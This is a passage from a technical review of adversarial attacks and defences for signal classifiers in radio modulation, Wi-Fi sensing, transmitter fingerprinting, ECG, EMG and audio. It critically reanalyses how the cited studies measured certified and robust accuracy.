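Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that σ = 0.001 gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness. They define σ as the standard deviation of the noise but also call 0.001 the noise variance, and the two readings give very different guarantees. They used 10,000 noisy copies and an error rate of 0.001, which limits the certified radius for any window to about 3.2 standard deviations.

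| Meaning of 0.001 | Standard deviation | Largest radius | PSR for a window of norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.001 | 0.003 | −50 dB |
| Variance | 0.032 | 0.10 | −20 dB |

The paper mentions certified accuracy at radii such as 0.01 and 0.02, which would be impossible under the first reading. This favours the second reading, but not conclusively, because Kim and colleagues used 0.001 as a standard deviation on the same data and network. The two readings differ by a factor of 1,000 in energy. At −20 dB the certificates would match the attacks that Maroto and colleagues trained against, while at −50 dB they would have almost no practical value.

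#### What the filter gained

On average, filtering combined with noise raised accuracy by 19.37 percentage points under one-step attacks and by 18.21 under PGD. Adversarial training and training with noise helped against weak attacks but lost their effect as the attacks became stronger, while the filter continued to help.

Unlike the certificates, these results were measured under attack, so their value depends on how the attacks were computed. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues do not state that they computed them through the filter. If an attacker does so, the chain rule means that the gradient has already passed through the filter, and an ℓ2 attack would put nearly all its energy at the frequencies that the filter lets through. The gains of 18 to 19 points may therefore be much too high.

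According to the abstract, filtered smoothing significantly outperforms both adversarial training and plain smoothing. The paper's description of its certified results does not support the claim about plain smoothing. It describes plain smoothing as consistently better than the other models, and filtered smoothing as better than adversarial training, with a relatively good balance between accuracy and robustness. The advantage over adversarial training is also less impressive than it sounds, because the adversarially trained networks had not been trained on noisy copies.

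### Cleaning the signal before classification

Two newer defences try to undo the attack before the classifier sees the signal. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, start with Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each part of an input contributes to the output. Their defence works as follows:

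1. A separate network detects whether a signal has been attacked.
2. The defender estimates Shapley values on 330 attacked signals whose schemes are known, and averages them for each of the 128 positions in the window.
3. The defender deletes the positions that harm the correct answer most.
4. The classifier trains further on 2,000 attacked signals with the same positions deleted.

Dong and colleagues compared the Shapley defence with adversarial training and randomised smoothing on RML2016.10a, at SNRs above 7 dB. Adversarial training did fairly well against the attack used in training. Smoothing was consistently better than adversarial training under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. In the image results, too, adversarial training protected less reliably against other kinds of attack. The Shapley defence beat both methods by more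 than 20% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under a repeated version of the one-step attack, its accuracy was about 51% higher than the undefended network's at the largest ℓ∞ budget, 0.1.

For a window of norm 1, that budget would allow a perturbation with more energy than the signal. The method also assumes that the defender has access to labelled signals altered by the same attack as the unknown ones. Dong and colleagues do not describe an attack adapted to the defence, although an attacker who knew which positions the defence deletes could concentrate the perturbation on the others.

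Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, use a generative model instead. They mix clean signals with Gaussian noise,

xₜ = t × signal + (1 − t) × noise

and train a network to recover the signal from xₜ and t. At test time, the defender treats the received signal as such a mixture with t = 0.85 and classifies the network's reconstruction. A lower t removes more of the attack but also more of the signal. On RML2018.01a at an SNR of 10 dB, accuracy without an attack was 80.39% for t = 0.90, 70.00% for 0.85 and 37.69% for 0.70.

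The denoiser took 1.21 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training. Under PGD attacks, the denoised classifier's accuracy was at least 20.58% higher than the adversarially trained classifier's in relative terms, or about 6 or 7 percentage points. Under the strongest Carlini–Wagner attack, the denoised classifier had an accuracy of 61.25%, compared with 32.12% for the adversarially trained one.

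Some results suggest that the attacks targeted only the classifier and not the denoiser in front of it. At t = 0.85 and the smallest budget, accuracy was 42.30% under PGD but 46.73% under AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger attack. At t = 0.70, accuracy under the same PGD attack was 38.97%, higher than with no attack. An attacker targeting the whole system could always leave the signal unchanged rather than raise accuracy, so unless the test signals differed, these attacks did not target the whole system. The adversarially trained classifier has no denoiser, so an attack on the classifier is an attack on the entire defence. The comparison therefore probably favours the denoiser.

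Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues had found the same problem in an earlier defence, which rejected signals that an autoencoder could not reconstruct well. The attacks published with that defence targeted only the classifier, so for their own comparison the team rewrote them to defeat both the classifier and the autoencoder.

| Defence | Test signals | Attacks | Computed through the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
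| Adversarial training (SafeAMC) | RML2018.01a, −20 to 30 dB | 20-step PGD, ℓ∞ | Yes |
| Calculated labels | Own simulations | 7-step PGD, ℓ∞ | Yes |
| Noise, label smoothing, rejection | RML2016.10a, 10 dB | One step, ℓ2 | Yes |
| Filtered smoothing | RML2016.10a | One step and PGD | Not stated |
| Shapley values | RML2016.10a, above 7 dB | Four types | Not stated |
| Denoising | RML2018.01a, 10 dB | Seven types | Not stated, probably not |

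The defences with the largest reported gains mostly have the weakest evidence that the attacks targeted them. Adversarial training has the most dependable gain, because it was tested against attacks that followed the gradient of the complete classifier. None of these studies bounds a network's Lipschitz constant or penalises its Jacobian, so they give no direct evidence of how such networks would perform on modulation data.

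### When the classes overlap

Modulation classifiers make some errors even when no one is attacking them. *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition*, a survey from 2022, found that all 14 networks it tested confused QAM16 with QAM64 and often misclassified WBFM as AM-DSB. In September 2026, *HFEMCNet* reported the same two confusions on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 4 dB. Better architectures have raised overall accuracy but have not eliminated these errors.

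The survey attributes the second confusion to pauses in the recorded speech that both analogue schemes carry. During a pause, the two signals are hard to tell apart. Maroto and colleagues attribute it to a dataset error that left only noise in the AM-DSB windows. On either account, the windows lack the information needed to distinguish the schemes, and no training method can restore it.

For QAM16 and QAM64, the windows are short and the points are close together. At eight samples per symbol, a 128-sample window contains 16 symbols, so it can include at most a quarter of QAM64's 64 points. With an average power of 1, neighbouring QAM64 points are 0.31 apart in each coordinate. At an SNR of 10 dB per symbol, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.22, which is enough to move many points more than halfway to a neighbouring point. In *Beyond Raw IQ* (2026), which compresses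 each signal to 16 numbers, the F1 score at low SNR was 83.26% for AM-SSB and 18.31% for QAM64. The F1 score combines the share of a scheme's signals that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that scheme.

Overlap between classes limits the accuracy of every defence. For example, suppose two equally common classes have average signals a distance of 2 apart, and each signal is its class average plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The best possible accuracy is Φ(1/s). An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move every signal straight towards the other class, which reduces the distance between the averages to 2 − 2ε and the best possible accuracy to Φ((1 − ε)/s).

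| Noise s | Best accuracy, no attack | Best accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.997% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 59.9% |

With weak noise, a good defence can make this attack almost harmless. At s = 1, the same attack lowers even the best possible classifier's accuracy by 15 points. With still stronger noise, the attack reduces accuracy by less, but only because accuracy is already low. An average over all SNRs mixes these cases, so low accuracy under attack may reflect a poor defence or signals that no classifier could identify. Reporting accuracy for each scheme and SNR, next to the theoretical best where it can be calculated, would distinguish the two.

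Randomised smoothing is a particular problem here because it adds noise to the signals. To certify a PSR of −20 dB for a window of norm 1 when 90% of the votes agree, σ has to be 0.078. Over 256 values, this noise has about 1.6 times the window's energy. Even a signal that arrived almost free of noise would reach the classifier at an SNR of about −2 dB, where many of the modulation schemes overlap. Filtering after adding the noise could raise the SNR to about 3 dB, minus the loss from any signal the filter removes.

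## Wi-Fi sensing and transmitter identification

Some radio classifiers use the way a room distorts Wi-Fi signals to infer what the people in it are doing or who they are. Others recognise a transmitter by small flaws in its hardware. Neither kind uses the data that the signal carries. Researchers have tried adversarial training and noise-based defences on these tasks, but how they counted robust predictions can make a defence look better or worse than it is.

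### How Wi-Fi signals reveal activity and identity

Wi-Fi divides its frequency band into many narrow subcarriers, and every packet begins with a preamble that the receiver knows in advance. If the router sends the preamble value x on a subcarrier and a device receives y, the device estimates the channel as the complex number h = y/x. Its size gives the change in the signal's strength, and its angle gives the phase shift. The device needs these estimates, called channel state information, to decode the rest of the packet.

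The estimates also depend on the people in the room, because bodies reflect radio waves. Suppose the direct wave arrives with an amplitude of 1 and a reflection from a person arrives with an amplitude of 0.3. When the two are in step, they add to 1.3. At 5 GHz the wavelength is about 6 cm, so if the person's movement lengthens the reflected path by 3 cm, the waves partly cancel and the total falls to 0.7. Each subcarrier has a slightly different wavelength, so it responds differently. Walking and falling therefore produce different patterns over time, and a person's gait can be distinctive enough to identify them even if they carry no device.

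An attacker who controls the router can falsify the estimates. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* adds a value b to the preamble. The device still divides by x, so its estimate becomes

h(x + b)/x = h + hb/x

If b is a fifth of x, the estimate rises by 20% at every receiving antenna. Unlike an attacker who alters the classifier's input directly, this attacker cannot choose a separate change for each antenna.

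### A benchmark for Wi-Fi sensing

*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) compared attacks and defences on classifiers of this kind. The substantially revised 2026 version tests five architectures on four public datasets for activity recognition and identification. One source of data, NTU-Fi, includes recordings of six activities, such as boxing, walking and falling, and of the gaits of 14 people. Another, CSI-Bench, has recordings from outside the laboratory.

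The strongest attacker in the study knows the network and can change the processed measurements just before they reach it. Perturbation budgets are set relative to the energy of each recording. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained both defences at 20 dB but attacked them at 10 dB, or perturbation-to-signal ratios (PSRs) of −20 and −10 dB, so the attacks had ten times the energy that the defences had been trained for. The table gives the robust accuracy averaged over the architectures.

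| Task | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition, NTU-Fi | 36.3% | 28.6% |
| Activity recognition, CSI-Bench | 9.0% | 22.5% |
| Identification | Near 100% | Near 100% |

The activity results varied widely from one architecture to another, so these averages say little about any particular network.

The mismatch in strength probably explains much of adversarial training's poor result. In the 2025 version, where training and attack were both at 20 dB, the larger networks had an average F1 score of 84.2% under attack on the NTU-Fi activities, compared with 97.6% without an attack. The two versions use different networks and measures, so the comparison between them is rough, but adversarial training worked much better against attacks of the strength used in training.

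### Why certified accuracy is higher than robust accuracy

On the NTU-Fi activities, the study reports a certified accuracy of 82.1% and a robust accuracy of 28.6% for smoothing. The two figures refer to very different perturbation budgets, since certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy at the same budget.

The average certified radius was 0.59. An NTU-Fi recording has 3 antennas, 114 subcarriers and 250 time steps, or 85,500 values. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes standardise the measurements, so a typical value has a size of about 1 and the whole recording has a norm of about √85,500, or 292. That gives:

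| | ℓ2 norm | PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 0.59 | −54 dB |
| Attack | 92 | −10 dB |

The attack's perturbation is about 157 times as large as the certified radius, so most certified predictions can fail under attack without contradicting their certificates.

This estimate assumes that the smoothed networks received standardised inputs, which is uncertain because the study's smoothing formula replaces negative values with zero after adding the noise. That would erase about half of a standardised recording, so the inputs may have had a different scale at that stage. If their typical size was 0.5, the radius would correspond to −48 dB. It would reach −10 dB only if the typical size was about 0.006, so the explanation does not depend on the exact scale.

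Certificates this small cover perturbations that are rarely dangerous even without a defence. In the 2025 version, attacks on undefended networks at a PSR of −40 dB succeeded on only 4.5% of NTU-Fi activity recordings on average, even though the perturbations had about 25 times as much energy as the estimated certified radius allows.

Certifying robustness to the −10 dB attack, which requires a radius of 92, would take noise with a σ of about 72 if 90% of the votes agree, while the measurements have a typical size of 1. Measurements at neighbouring subcarriers and times carry much of the same information, so a network could average out some of the noise, but probably not enough.

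### Why robust accuracy can be higher than clean accuracy

In some rows of the study's results, a network is more accurate under attack than without one, probably because the two accuracies are calculated over different sets of recordings. In the 2025 version, robust accuracy is one minus the attack's success rate, counted only over recordings that the network classifies correctly without an attack. Clean accuracy counts all recordings.

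If a network classifies 50 of 100 recordings correctly, and 40 of those are still classified correctly under attack, its clean accuracy is 50%. Its robust accuracy is 80% as a share of the 50 correctly classified recordings, but 40% as a share of all recordings, which is the usual measure.

This way of counting also makes defences harder to compare. A defence that lowers clean accuracy leaves fewer recordings in the count, and those that remain may be the easiest. To compare two defences fairly, one would have to multiply each network's robust accuracy by its clean accuracy.

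### Whether smoothing is the stronger defence

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that smoothing is the stronger defence overall, but their activity-recognition results are mixed. Adversarial training did better by 7.7 percentage points on NTU-Fi, and smoothing did better by 13.5 points on CSI-Bench. Averaged over both datasets, smoothing leads by about 3 points, a small gap compared with the differences between architectures. The certified accuracy of 82.1% adds little support for their conclusion because it applies to perturbations much weaker than those in the attack.

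The identification results also don't favour either defence. Both defences scored near 100%, but the only attacks on identification were targeted ones, which try to make the network name one particular wrong person. Untargeted attacks are easier because any error counts as a success. In the 2025 version, targeted PGD attacks on undefended networks succeeded on an average of 33.8% of the gait recordings, while untargeted PGD and DeepFool attacks succeeded on 57.4%. The 2026 version describes identification as inherently resistant, but part of that resistance may come from using only targeted attacks.

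The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that smoothing held up better on CSI-Bench when the attack was much stronger than expected. The computation it requires is also a serious drawback on the routers and small sensors where Wi-Fi sensing is likely to run.

### Larger networks were not more robust

The 2026 version reports that simple architectures consistently resisted attacks better than high-capacity networks borrowed from image and sequence processing. The 2025 version reported the opposite, with networks of 29,000 to 82,000 weights being easier to attack than networks of 227,000 to 11 million. On the NTU-Fi activities, attacks succeeded on average 41.7% of the time against the smaller networks and 26.9% against the larger ones.

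However, the small networks in the 2025 version also shared the same kind of encoder, a first stage that compresses the recording before classification. Attacks at 20 dB computed on one small network fooled another small network 57.1% of the time, compared with 2.2% between the larger networks, which had little in common. The encoder may therefore have caused the weakness that the earlier version associated with size. Together, the two versions give no reason to expect either more or fewer weights to make a Wi-Fi classifier robust.

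### Attacks that obey the physics of the channel

An attack on the input can change each subcarrier, antenna and moment separately, but a real channel ties them together. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes therefore restrict some attacks. In the method that the 2025 version sets out, the attacker adjusts the perturbation after every step:

1. Blend neighbouring subcarriers, so that they change together.
2. Smooth the perturbation over time, because people move slowly compared with the sampling rate.
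3. Give the antennas the correlation that they have in real recordings.
4. Rescale the result to the permitted energy.

In the 2026 version, such constraints cut the success rate of attacks on activity recognition from 53.5% to 27.1% in one setting and from 75.4% to 19.3% in another. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes infer that unconstrained attacks greatly overestimate the danger from real transmissions.

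The reduction is large, but its exact size depends on how well the attack searches. The 2025 version reported a fall from 47.6% to 0.2% on the NTU-Fi activities and described the constrained attacks as almost entirely neutralised. Part of that fall may come from the procedure, because over 100 steps it blurs whatever the attack added in the first step up to 100 times. A better attack would optimise an unsmoothed pattern, smooth it once, and calculate the gradient through the smoothing. The success rates of constrained attacks are therefore lower bounds on what a physically limited attacker could achieve.

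Attacks on Wi-Fi sensing also work in real transmissions. The preamble attack described above, called GRAW, is meant to protect people from a device that monitors them without consent. In a test with real radios at a PSR of −4 dB, the activity classifier lost more than half of its accuracy, while 99.7% of packets still arrived intact. The perturbation had about four times the relative energy of the benchmark's −10 dB attacks, but GRAW worked without knowledge of the target network or of when its input windows began.

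### Recognising a transmitter by its hardware

Each transmitter distorts its signal slightly differently because of small flaws in its oscillator and amplifier. A classifier can learn to recognize transmitters by these distortions, a technique called radio-frequency fingerprinting. A wireless network can use it to check that a message comes from a trusted device.

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, Sagduyu and Erpek (2024) trained a small convolutional network to tell two LoRa transmitters apart, using the fast gradient sign method to create perturbed training signals. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −3 dB, where the perturbation has half the signal's energy, this adversarial training reduced the same attack's success rate from 98.7% to 0.29%.

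However, the defended network was only 96.0% accurate without an attack. If the success rate counts all errors, as Sagduyu and Erpek's definition implies, the network made fewer errors on attacked signals (0.29%) than on clean ones (about 4%). A one-step attack uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, and with only two classes the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation's pattern. A multi-step attack would show whether any robustness remains. Sagduyu and Erpek caution that their defence may not work against other attacks, and leave randomised smoothing to future work.

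### Adversarial training and noise against a hidden transmitter

In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) compare adversarial training with a method they call Gaussian smoothing. This method trains on noisy copies of the signals, as Kim and colleagues do, but takes no vote at test time, so it provides no robustness certificate.

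Their setting also differs from the Wi-Fi benchmark in other ways. The classifier belongs to an eavesdropper who wants to know whether a signal comes from one of 5 trusted transmitters or one of 25 untrusted ones. The attacker is the transmitter, which perturbs its own preamble to hide. It computes the perturbation using the intended receiver's network and relies on the eavesdropper's network making the same mistake. Such transferred attacks are usually weaker than attacks computed on the target network itself. The data are recordings of real Wi-Fi devices, with four days used for training and a fifth day for testing.

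Without a defence, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell to as low as 30% under one-step attacks and 20% under PGD. Yuan and Sahay's own defence converts the signal into a spectrogram and classifies that instead. It was 87.9% accurate without an attack, and they measured the other defences against it:

- Adversarial training began to lose accuracy at a PSR of about −27 dB. Under one-step attacks, the spectrogram classifier was up to 40 percentage points more accurate.
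- Noise training was slightly more accurate than the spectrogram classifier under weak PGD attacks, and fell behind only above about −21 dB. Under one-step attacks, it fell behind at about −20 dB.

Noise training therefore seems to have tolerated perturbations several decibels stronger than adversarial training did. This may be because a transferred perturbation does not follow the eavesdropper's gradient and so acts more like random noise. The modulation studies that favoured adversarial training attacked the defended network itself, so their results do not conflict with this one.

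Above a certain perturbation strength, the network trained on one-step attacks became more accurate as the perturbation grew, and above −10 dB it outperformed even the spectrogram classifier. Yuan and Sahay attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, the kind of failure that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw in one-step training on ImageNet.

The precision and recall that Yuan and Sahay report imply that about three quarters of the test signals came from the same group, trusted or untrusted. A classifier that always named that group would therefore have a baseline accuracy of about 75%. Under strong PGD attacks, the spectrogram classifier's accuracy levelled off at about 80%, only slightly above this baseline, when its architecture differed from the receiver's. It fell to 60%, below the baseline, when the two architectures were the same.

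The spectrogram helps because the transferred perturbations put most of their energy into high or low frequencies, while the classifier relies mainly on middle frequencies. Yuan and Sahay prove that the middle frequencies change little under such perturbations, but the proof assumes that the attacker avoids them. When they let the transmitter compute its attack using the eavesdropper's spectrogram classifier, accuracy fell to a low level as the perturbation grew stronger.

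## Audio, heart, muscle and other time-series signals

Researchers have also tried gradient penalties, Lipschitz constraints, adversarial training and smoothing on heart, muscle and sound recordings. These signals raise some problems of their own. Medical datasets can be small, many classifiers work on features computed from the signal rather than the raw signal, and two recordings of the same event rarely have the same timing.

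### A noise-to-signal penalty for heart signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a penalty for ECG classifiers that compares the possible change in the correct class's score with the score itself. In a ReLU network, this score has the form z = w·x + b around an input x, where w is its gradient. As long as a perturbation δ switches no neuron on or off, it changes the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, this is at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. The noise-to-signal ratio is therefore at most

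ratio = ε ‖w‖₁ / |z|

If the score is 1 and ‖w‖₁ is 4, a perturbation budget of 0.1 can change the score by up to 40%. For inputs that the network already classifies correctly, training adds β log(1 + ratio) to the loss, with ε set to 1. The other loss terms push the correct class's score towards 1 and the rest towards 0.

Dividing all scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network cannot reduce this penalty by rescaling its scores, as it can with a Jacobian penalty. However, the ratio ignores the slopes of the other classes' scores. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 2, and another class has a score of 0 and a gradient in the opposite direction whose absolute entries sum to 8. Changing each input value by 0.1 can lower the correct score by only 20%, so the change looks harmless by the ratio, but it also raises the other score by 0.8, and the two classes tie at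 0.8.

Ma and Liang tested the penalty on two datasets. MIT-BIH contains single heartbeats in five classes, each stored as 187 numbers. CPSC2018 contains whole recordings in nine classes, and they padded or cut each recording to 33,792 time steps. The table gives accuracy on MIT-BIH at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, with signal values scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Network and training | No attack | 100-step PGD | Smooth attack |
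|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 93.83% | 0.00% | 2.25% |
| Convolutional, Jacobian penalty | 88.53% | 50.11% | 63.77% |
| Convolutional, adversarial | 91.17% | 64.74% | 73.80% |
| Convolutional, noise-to-signal penalty | 93.33% | 72.36% | 85.39% |
| Fully connected, Jacobian penalty | 87.20% | 38.48% | 50.25% |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 90.87% | 57.07% | 24.47% |
| Fully connected, noise-to-signal penalty | 89.99% | 73.43% | 81.15% |

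The smooth attack was designed for ECGs. It blurs the perturbation with Gaussian curves because PGD leaves square-edged steps that no heart would produce (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024, *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*).

Blurring only averages neighbouring values, so the blurred perturbation stays within the budget, and PGD could in principle find every perturbation that the smooth attack uses. Yet the adversarially trained, fully connected network did much worse under the smooth attack. PGD had therefore missed many perturbations that fool the network, and the network's robust accuracy is at most 24.47%, not the 57.07% measured under PGD.

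The noise-to-signal penalty also protected the convolutional network better than adversarial training did when attacks were stronger than those used in that training. Under PGD with a budget of 0.2, the network kept 38.99% accuracy with the penalty and 0.65% after adversarial training at 0.1. But the penalty saved little training time. Training the network on MIT-BIH took 8.89 hours with the noise-to-signal penalty, 8.61 with the Jacobian penalty and 9.17 with adversarial training.

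On CPSC2018, the advantage almost disappears. At a budget of 0.01, the networks with the noise-to-signal and Jacobian penalties each classified 303 of 450 test recordings correctly, and the adversarially trained network classified 286. At 0.03, the Jacobian penalty did better, with 37.56% against 30.22%.

### How reliable the comparison is

The results depend heavily on the choice of training run. For the fully connected network on MIT-BIH, penalty weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gave validation accuracies of 48.02%, 73.30% and 59.32% under PGD at a budget of 0.1. These large jumps between neighbouring weights suggest that the runs varied by chance. Ma and Liang chose 0.4, the weight with the best overall score. The median accuracy of their nine runs was 50.23%, below the 57.18% of the adversarially trained network they selected.

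Choosing the weight on CPSC2018 was even harder because the validation set had only 45 recordings. Ordinary validation accuracy was 73.33%, 93.33% and 66.67% at weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The chosen network, with a weight of 1.0, scored 83.33% on the test set.

An earlier version of the work, *Improve robustness of DNN for ECG signal classification* (Ma and Liang, 2020), reported that a fully connected network trained with the penalty kept 61% accuracy under 100-step PGD at a budget of 0.1, but only about 51% under the gradient-free attack SPSA, which suggests gradient masking. The SPSA test used only 810 heartbeats, so a different mix of signals may explain part of the gap. But PGD had also not converged, since increasing it from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 69% to 61%. The penalty clearly helps compared with ordinary training, but its lead over adversarial training is uncertain.

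The loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training also varies between heart datasets. Wiedeman and Wang trained ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. On CPSC2018, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 80.28% to 58.37% and raised accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.05 only from 13.46% to 21.75%. On PhysioNet 2017, which has single-channel recordings in four classes, ordinary accuracy barely changed, while accuracy under a moderately strong attack rose from 2.81% to 53.34%. Wiedeman and Wang attribute the difference to the larger inputs of CPSC2018, which need larger networks.

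The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy also depends on the strength of the training attack. In Ma and Liang's experiments on CPSC2018, training at a budget of 0.01 raised accuracy from 79.56% to 82.67%, but training at 0.05 lowered it to 73.11%.

Wiedeman and Wang's method aims to recognise unreliable predictions rather than prevent them. It gives the networks in an ensemble different frequency bands and penalises them for learning similar features. Under the strongest attacks on CPSC2018, the ensemble misclassified every recording, but its networks usually disagreed enough to mark the prediction as uncertain, so a doctor could review the recording.

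### A heart-signal classifier built on ℓ∞ distances

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, combined adversarial training of the whole network with two defences built into its layers. The network starts with convolutional layers, some of which learn to suppress channels that matter little for the predicted class. It ends with layers of ℓ∞-distance neurons, which cannot increase the ℓ∞ distance between two inputs.

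They report scores of 91.03% on MIT-BIH and 83.01% on CPSC2018 under PGD. These are not accuracies. The score, which Ma and Liang introduced, is

√(ordinary accuracy × average accuracy under attack)

with the average taken here over budgets from 0 to 0.1.

The model has no certificate for changes to the ECG itself, because nothing limits how much the convolutional layers magnify a perturbation before it reaches the 1-Lipschitz last layers. If the convolutional layers turned a change of 0.01 in the signal into a change of 1 in the features, the guarantee would apply only to the change of 1.

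Chen and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The table gives the scores under PGD, starting from ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network.

| Network | Adversarial training | MIT-BIH | CPSC2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 56.79% | 18.42% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 68.81% | 31.85% |
| With channel suppression | Yes | 82.95% | 76.07% |
| With ℓ∞-distance layers | Yes | 85.67% | 50.28% |
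| With both | No | 53.04% | 46.76% |
| With both | Yes | 91.03% | 83.01% |

Removing adversarial training lowered the full model's score by more than 36 points on each dataset, and the model then did worse than an ordinary ResNet-18 on MIT-BIH. Adding the ℓ∞-distance layers to a network that already had channel suppression and adversarial training raised the score by 8.1 points on MIT-BIH and 6.9 on CPSC2018.

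The distance layers appear to help more when added alone, but the 68.81% score for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 on MIT-BIH may be a misprint. The corresponding F1-based score is 83.39%, and the two scores are nearly equal in most other rows. By the F1-based score, the distance layers alone added only 3.1 points.

The CPSC2018 score is also too high, because PGD was a weak attack on this model. At a budget of 0.01, accuracy under PGD was 84.89%, the same as without an attack. A multi-step gradient sign attack with momentum reduced it to 61.33% at the same budget. PGD may have been weak because ℓ∞-distance neurons have sparse gradients.

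A network's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so it is at most 61.33% at every budget from 0.01 to 0.1, which limits the score to about 74%. On MIT-BIH, by contrast, PGD was the stronger of the two attacks.

Chen and colleagues compare their score of 83.01% with 46.99% for the noise-to-signal penalty. Ma and Liang had reported 79.67% for the same network, but they averaged only up to a budget of 0.01, above which they considered the noise noticeable. Over that range, Chen and colleagues' PGD results give a score of 85.0%. Their lead therefore falls from 36 points to about 5, and the stronger attack could eliminate the remaining difference.

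### Muscle signals and non-negative weights

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. A classifier can recognise hand gestures from EMG signals recorded by electrodes on the forearm, for example to control an assistive device. In *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, Neacșu (2023) limited the Lipschitz constant of such classifiers by allowing only weights that are zero or positive.

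Non-negative weights remove the main difficulty in computing the constant. At any input, the Jacobian of a network with m layers is

Wₘ Dₘ₋₁ … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where each W is a weight matrix and each D is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes, which for ReLU are 0 or 1. If the weights can have either sign, switching off a neuron may remove a term that cancelled another, and so make the network steeper. With non-negative weights there is nothing to cancel. Every entry of the product is largest when all the slopes are 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most the norm of Wₘ…W₂W₁. The network reaches this value wherever all its neurons are active.

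The usual product of layer constants can be much larger than the true constant. In the earlier example, the first layer multiplies a pair of values by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The product is 100, but the true constant is 1, with or without ReLU between the layers.

*Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) proves the general result for activations that act on each value separately, and shows that it can fail for others, such as sorting. If the activation between the layers above swaps the two values, the first value is multiplied by 10 twice, and the Lipschitz constant really is 100.

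The restriction limits what such a network can compute, because none of its scores can fall when an input value rises. Neacșu later proposed networks whose weights are almost all non-negative but which can represent any ordinary network, and found them more accurate and more robust on images.

Neacșu trains the gesture classifiers by following each gradient step with a projection. The projection moves the weights to the nearest values that are non-negative and keep the norm of the product of the weight matrices below a chosen limit. The table compares this method with two other sets of constraints.

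| Dataset | Accuracy | Constant, product constraint | Constant, other constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 gestures | 95% | 0.95 | 11.2 and 139,000 |
| 13 gestures | 95% | 1.25 | 11.9 and 231 million |
| 24 gestures | 85% | 1.96 | 19.7 and 463 million |
| 53 gestures | 85% | 3.88 | 20.2 and 2.9 billion |

On the seven-gesture data, lowering the constant from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced accuracy from 95% to 75%. This loss comes from training rather than the limit itself, because dividing the 95% network's scores by 2.7 would also lower its constant to 0.35 without changing its predictions.

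The network that Neacșu considered the best compromise had an accuracy of 92.95% and a constant of 0.87, while the best conventionally trained network reached 99.78%. Neacșu attacked both networks, and a conventional one with about 93% accuracy, using five gradient-based methods, and concluded that the constraint improved robustness. Neacșu also ran tests with noise added to the raw signals, to imitate poor contact caused by hair or sweat, and with gestures recorded from ten volunteers. Neacsu, Pesquet and Burileanu published the method in a journal article, *EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks* (2024).

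The Lipschitz bound covers changes to the network's input features, not to the raw muscle signal. The system first reduces each quarter-second window to eight numbers per electrode, which might include a measure of the signal's energy, and the network receives the resulting 64 or 80 features. A guarantee for the raw signal would also need a bound on how much this step can magnify a perturbation.

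### Where the noise is added in audio

Audio classifiers also transform a recording before classifying it, which makes it easy to misread a smoothing certificate. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, point out that the certified radius applies only to the list of numbers that received the noise. They compared three choices:

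- **Waveform:** add noise to the sound samples and classify the result.
- **Features:** compute log-mel features, the logarithms of the energy in 64 frequency bands over time, and add noise to those.
- **Post-processed waveform:** add noise to the sound samples, then clip or rescale the noisy recording before classifying it.

The experiments used one-second spoken commands in 12 classes and five-second environmental sounds in 50 classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each recording. With waveform noise of σ = 0.02, the smoothed classifier was correct with a non-zero certified radius on 92.10% of the commands and 65.53% of the environmental sounds.

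These radii are tiny relative to the sound. At σ = 0.02, the median was 0.064 for both datasets, which corresponds to a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −66 dB for the commands and −73 dB for the environmental sounds. Both medians equal 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 copies allow, so the vote was unanimous for at least half of the recordings in each dataset, and the number of copies limited their radii. The ratios differ by 7 dB because the environmental sounds are five times as long and, at the same average power, have five times the energy.

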